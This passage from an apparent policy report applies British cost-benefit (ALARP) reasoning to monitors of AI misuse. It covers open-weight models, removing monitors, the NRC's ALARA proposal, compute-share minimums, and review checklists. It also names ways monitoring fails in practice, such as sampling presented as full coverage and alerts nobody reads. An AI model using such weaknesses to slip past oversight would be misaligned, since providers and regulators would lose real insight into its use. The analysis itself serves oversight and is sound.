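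before withdrawal. A model with a billion exchanges a day would reach that total in 17 days. One with 10 million a day would take almost five years, so a provider that planned to withdraw it within a year could leave the cascade out.

The provider should look for cheaper options before relying on this result. A classifier that reads only text may work on the older model without refitting. The provider could also stop the older model from using tools, or move its customers to a newer model sooner. It must also base the calculation on the date it actually expects to withdraw the model. If it rejects a monitor because the model has three months left, and then sells the model for another two years, it has left out most of the monitor's benefit.

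### Open-weight models already released

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. The developer can't add a monitor to copies other people already have, however cheap monitors become. HSE limits the assessment to risks that a duty-holder can control, or whose consequences it can mitigate, through the conduct of its business. After release, the developer can still monitor any version it runs itself and publish a probe or classifier for others to use.

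Companies that run the model for customers have the weights and can read the activations, so they can build their own probes. If the 1974 Act applies to them, they have to review their monitoring as costs fall, like any other provider. They also can't assume that the model will soon go out of use, because no developer can withdraw it. But someone who runs a copy at home to cause harm will leave the monitor off.

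The developer's main decision therefore comes before release. HSE expects a duty-holder to consider risks over the whole life of a project. For an open-weight model, that includes years when better monitors exist but nobody can force users to run them. HSE accepts that it can't reject a design if the "very essence or ethos of the business" depends on it, and a developer might argue that its business depends on publishing the weights in this way. HSE could then ask only for the risks of that design to be ALARP, but it expects such cases to be rare. A company that also sells access to its models through its own servers would find this argument harder to make.

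### Removing a monitor

In British guidance, "reverse ALARP" means using a cost-benefit argument to remove an existing precaution. HSE lets a duty-holder relax its controls when circumstances change, if the risk stays as low as reasonably practicable. HSE's withdrawn guidance called relaxation "exceptional" and gave two examples: new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, and a large fall in the number of people at risk. Similarly, an AI provider might find that a model can't give useful help with poisons, or might restrict a public model to a few researchers.

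Cost alone will rarely justify removing a monitor, because the provider has already paid to build it and can't recover that money. In the illustrative case, the small competitor doesn't have to build the cascade, because the development cost pushes the total over the limit. But if that cost is a one-off and the competitor has already paid it, only the running cost of $20 per million exchanges is left. That is below the limit, so the competitor must keep the cascade on.

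Removing a monitor can still pass the test. A provider that voluntarily ran the reviewing model on all traffic, instead of using the cascade, could go back to the cascade because doing so would save $138.7 million a year and allow another $450,000 of harm, a ratio of 308. A company that tries an expensive monitor therefore does not have to keep it permanently, unless HSE has recognised that monitor as good practice in the meantime.

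A provider can also drop an old monitor when a new one catches everything that the old one did. It should first check this by running both on the same harmful cases. Switching a monitor off temporarily also needs a decision, and the provider should record what will control the risk in the meantime. OpenAI, for example, turned off some protections for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

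### The ratchet objection and the NRC proposal

Critics can object that under this duty, each fall in cost makes another monitor compulsory, and the provider rarely gets to remove one. The provider could end up maintaining thirty monitors, each of which looked reasonable when it was added.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made a similar complaint about its own rules in July 2026. For about fifty years it has told nuclear plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive material to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. ALARA resembles ALARP but has no gross disproportion test. After President Trump directed the NRC by executive order to reconsider the principle, it proposed removing ALARA from its regulations.

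ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to the dose, however small. On that assumption, there is always a little more risk to remove. Companies were supposed to stop when a further reduction was no longer reasonable, but according to the NRC, they came to feel they had to use any available means of reducing the dose, and the rules often applied "without a reasonable stopping point". The NRC also found the principle too subjective and open to inconsistent enforcement. Companies differed widely in how much they would spend to avoid a given dose, and most had spending limits well above the NRC's own figure.

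The proposal keeps the annual radiation dose limits of 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public (a whole-body CT scan gives about 1 rem). Below these limits, requirements increase in steps. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, reports that companies must train workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor the individual doses of those who may receive more than 0.5 rem. NRC chairman Ho Nieh, in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, contrasts these fixed steps with an "open-ended expectation" that companies should always reduce exposure further.

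Supporters include Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist. She told Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, that ALARA was a fair idea but that people disagree about what is reasonable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said that ALARA had kept doses very low despite its faults. He told McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, that the NRC should improve the principle, which already allows trade-offs. Lyman also objected to a related proposal to raise the limit for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former environmental officials, called the changes "deeply flawed" in *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026).

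The public could comment until 31 August 2026, and the NRC must respond to significant comments before it issues a final rule, according to ANS's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*. In July the NRC expected to finish within months, but it did not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. The US Department of Energy, which has its own radiation rules, has already stopped using ALARA.

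### Whether the duty has a stopping point

The NRC's proposal weakens the case for replacing a cost test with a fixed limit. The NRC considered relying on limits alone but decided that the science did not support it, because nobody has established a dose below which radiation is harmless. Under the proposal, companies could still argue that a further precaution costs too much. Zhang reports that the NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem (one rem received by one person) as an example of a reasonable threshold. On the usual estimate of five or six deaths per 10,000 person-rem, this is about $9 million or $10 million per death. That is close to the values American officials use elsewhere, so the threshold seems to include no disproportion factor.

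The expected savings are also small. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save industry about $9.5 million a year, although it could not quantify every effect. Even if all of those savings went to the country's 90-plus power reactors, and none to hospitals or other users, each reactor would save roughly $100,000 a year. The NRC says companies could keep their present programmes, which may partly explain the low figure. But the estimate is still weak evidence that ALARA itself imposes huge costs, and Fingleton's British examples had a similar weakness.

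The British test also has a built-in limit, because all of a provider's monitors together can't prevent more harm than there is. If the provider judges each addition by its extra cost and extra benefit, then

total required cost ≤ disproportion factor × total expected harm.

In the illustrative case, the expected harm is $3 million a year and the factor is 10, so the provider never has to spend more than $30 million a year, about 4% of the cost of running the model. Once the cascade has prevented 60% of the harm, even a perfect additional monitor is required only if it costs $12 million a year or less. Falling prices can increase the number of monitors the provider has to run, but they can't raise the $30 million limit. A more dangerous model can raise it, because the expected harm is greater.

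This limit holds only if people do the calculation. The ratchet becomes a problem if inspectors or managers add every available monitor without asking what it prevents, as the NRC believes happened with radiation. It could also arise if HSE recognised many monitors as good practice and never withdrew that recognition, because a provider can't normally use cost to argue against good practice. HSE could reduce the problem by reviewing old monitors whenever it recognises new ones. Providers should also count the engineers' time each extra monitor takes and the false alarms it raises.

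A fixed limit has the opposite fault, because it gives companies already below the limit no reason to make cheap improvements. Suppose a worker receives 3 rem a year and a $1,000 shield would prevent 1 rem of that. The 5 rem limit alone does not require the shield, although the shield costs less than a fifth of the NRC's example threshold. Similarly, if a regulator allowed an AI provider one expected death a year, a provider with 0.9 expected deaths could refuse a monitor that cost almost nothing.

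### A fixed share of compute

Requiring every provider to use a fixed percentage of its compute for monitoring would also stop the ratchet. Nobody would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, auditors could check the figure from computing records, and providers would know in advance how much compute to set aside. But a provider could meet the requirement with a poor monitor, because the percentage measures only how much compute the monitor uses.

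Anthropic's first generation of classifiers would have met a 5% spending minimum, but the much cheaper system that replaced it would not have. To comply, Anthropic would have had to spend more on something else, whether or not that prevented much harm.

In the illustrative case, a 5% minimum would come to $36.5 million a year. The cascade would cost $7.3 million, and running the reviewing model on the agents would cost about another $1.4 million. The provider could spend the remaining $27.8 million running that model on about a fifth of its other traffic, but this would prevent only about $46,000 of harm a year, so the spending would be about 600 times the harm prevented.

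The same percentage could later be too low. With a factor of 10, the provider would have to pay at most $18 million a year for the cascade, or 2.5% of the cost of running the model. If that running cost fell by 70% a year while traffic and harm stayed the same, $18 million would be 8% of it after one year and 27% after two. A provider that treated 5% as a ceiling might then refuse a monitor that the law required.

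A percentage is more useful as a warning sign. If a provider's monitoring falls from 5% of its compute to 1%, the provider should be able to show whether it found a method that uses less compute or reduced its coverage. It also needs to be clear what the percentage is a share of. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI, but *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the research team never received that share.

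### What a written decision should contain

At the largest chemical sites, operators should include their ALARP argument in the safety report that the law requires, according to HSE. AI providers have no equivalent report, so they need to create their own record. It should let someone outside the company repeat the calculation, and should contain:

- the model, the traffic and the kinds of harm it covers, with the legal test and disproportion factor used for them
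- the good practice the provider looked at, and when
- every option it considered, including partial coverage and combinations of monitors
- the cost of each option, with the date and source of each price, and any savings subtracted
- the expected harm, as a range, with the reasons for it
- the measured coverage, detection rate, false-alarm rate and share of detections acted on in time
- the ratio for each option, and whether the answer changes under more cautious assumptions
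- the decision, who made it, the price that would reverse it, and the date of the next review

If the provider rejects a monitor, it should also record what it will do about the remaining risk.

### Errors to look for

A reviewer can find many mistakes without knowing much about AI. The table lists five that can make a monitor look too expensive or existing monitoring look better than it is.

| Error | How it shows | What to check |
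|---|---|---|
| Old prices | Prices have no date, or belong to a monitor that engineers would no longer choose | Repeat the calculation with the cheapest monitor that now works as well |
| Deluxe options | The provider costs only a large reviewing model on all traffic | Ask for the cost of a probe, a cascade and a monitor for the riskiest traffic |
| Pleading poverty | The provider compares the cost with its profits or funding | Remove the comparison and use the harm prevented |
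| Sampling presented as full coverage | The provider claims to monitor every agent, but its logs contain scores for only some exchanges | Divide the exchanges scored by the exchanges served |
| Flags nobody reads | Alerts stay open for weeks, or staff close them in bulk | Compare the time needed to review the alerts with the staff hours available |

The reviewer should also check that the provider has subtracted its savings, explained its disproportion factor and tested other assumptions.

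Unread alerts can distort the calculation. In the earlier weapons example, 5,000 false alarms a day needed about 52 reviewers. If the provider in the illustrative case faced the same number but hired only ten reviewers, they could read about a fifth of the alerts. If the cascade prevented harm only when someone read the alert, the share of harm prevented would fall from 60% to about 12%. The ratio of cost to benefit would rise to about 23, and the provider might conclude that it could switch the cascade off. With all 52 reviewers, the ratio is 6.2, so if the factor is 10, the provider must hire the other 42 and keep the cascade running.
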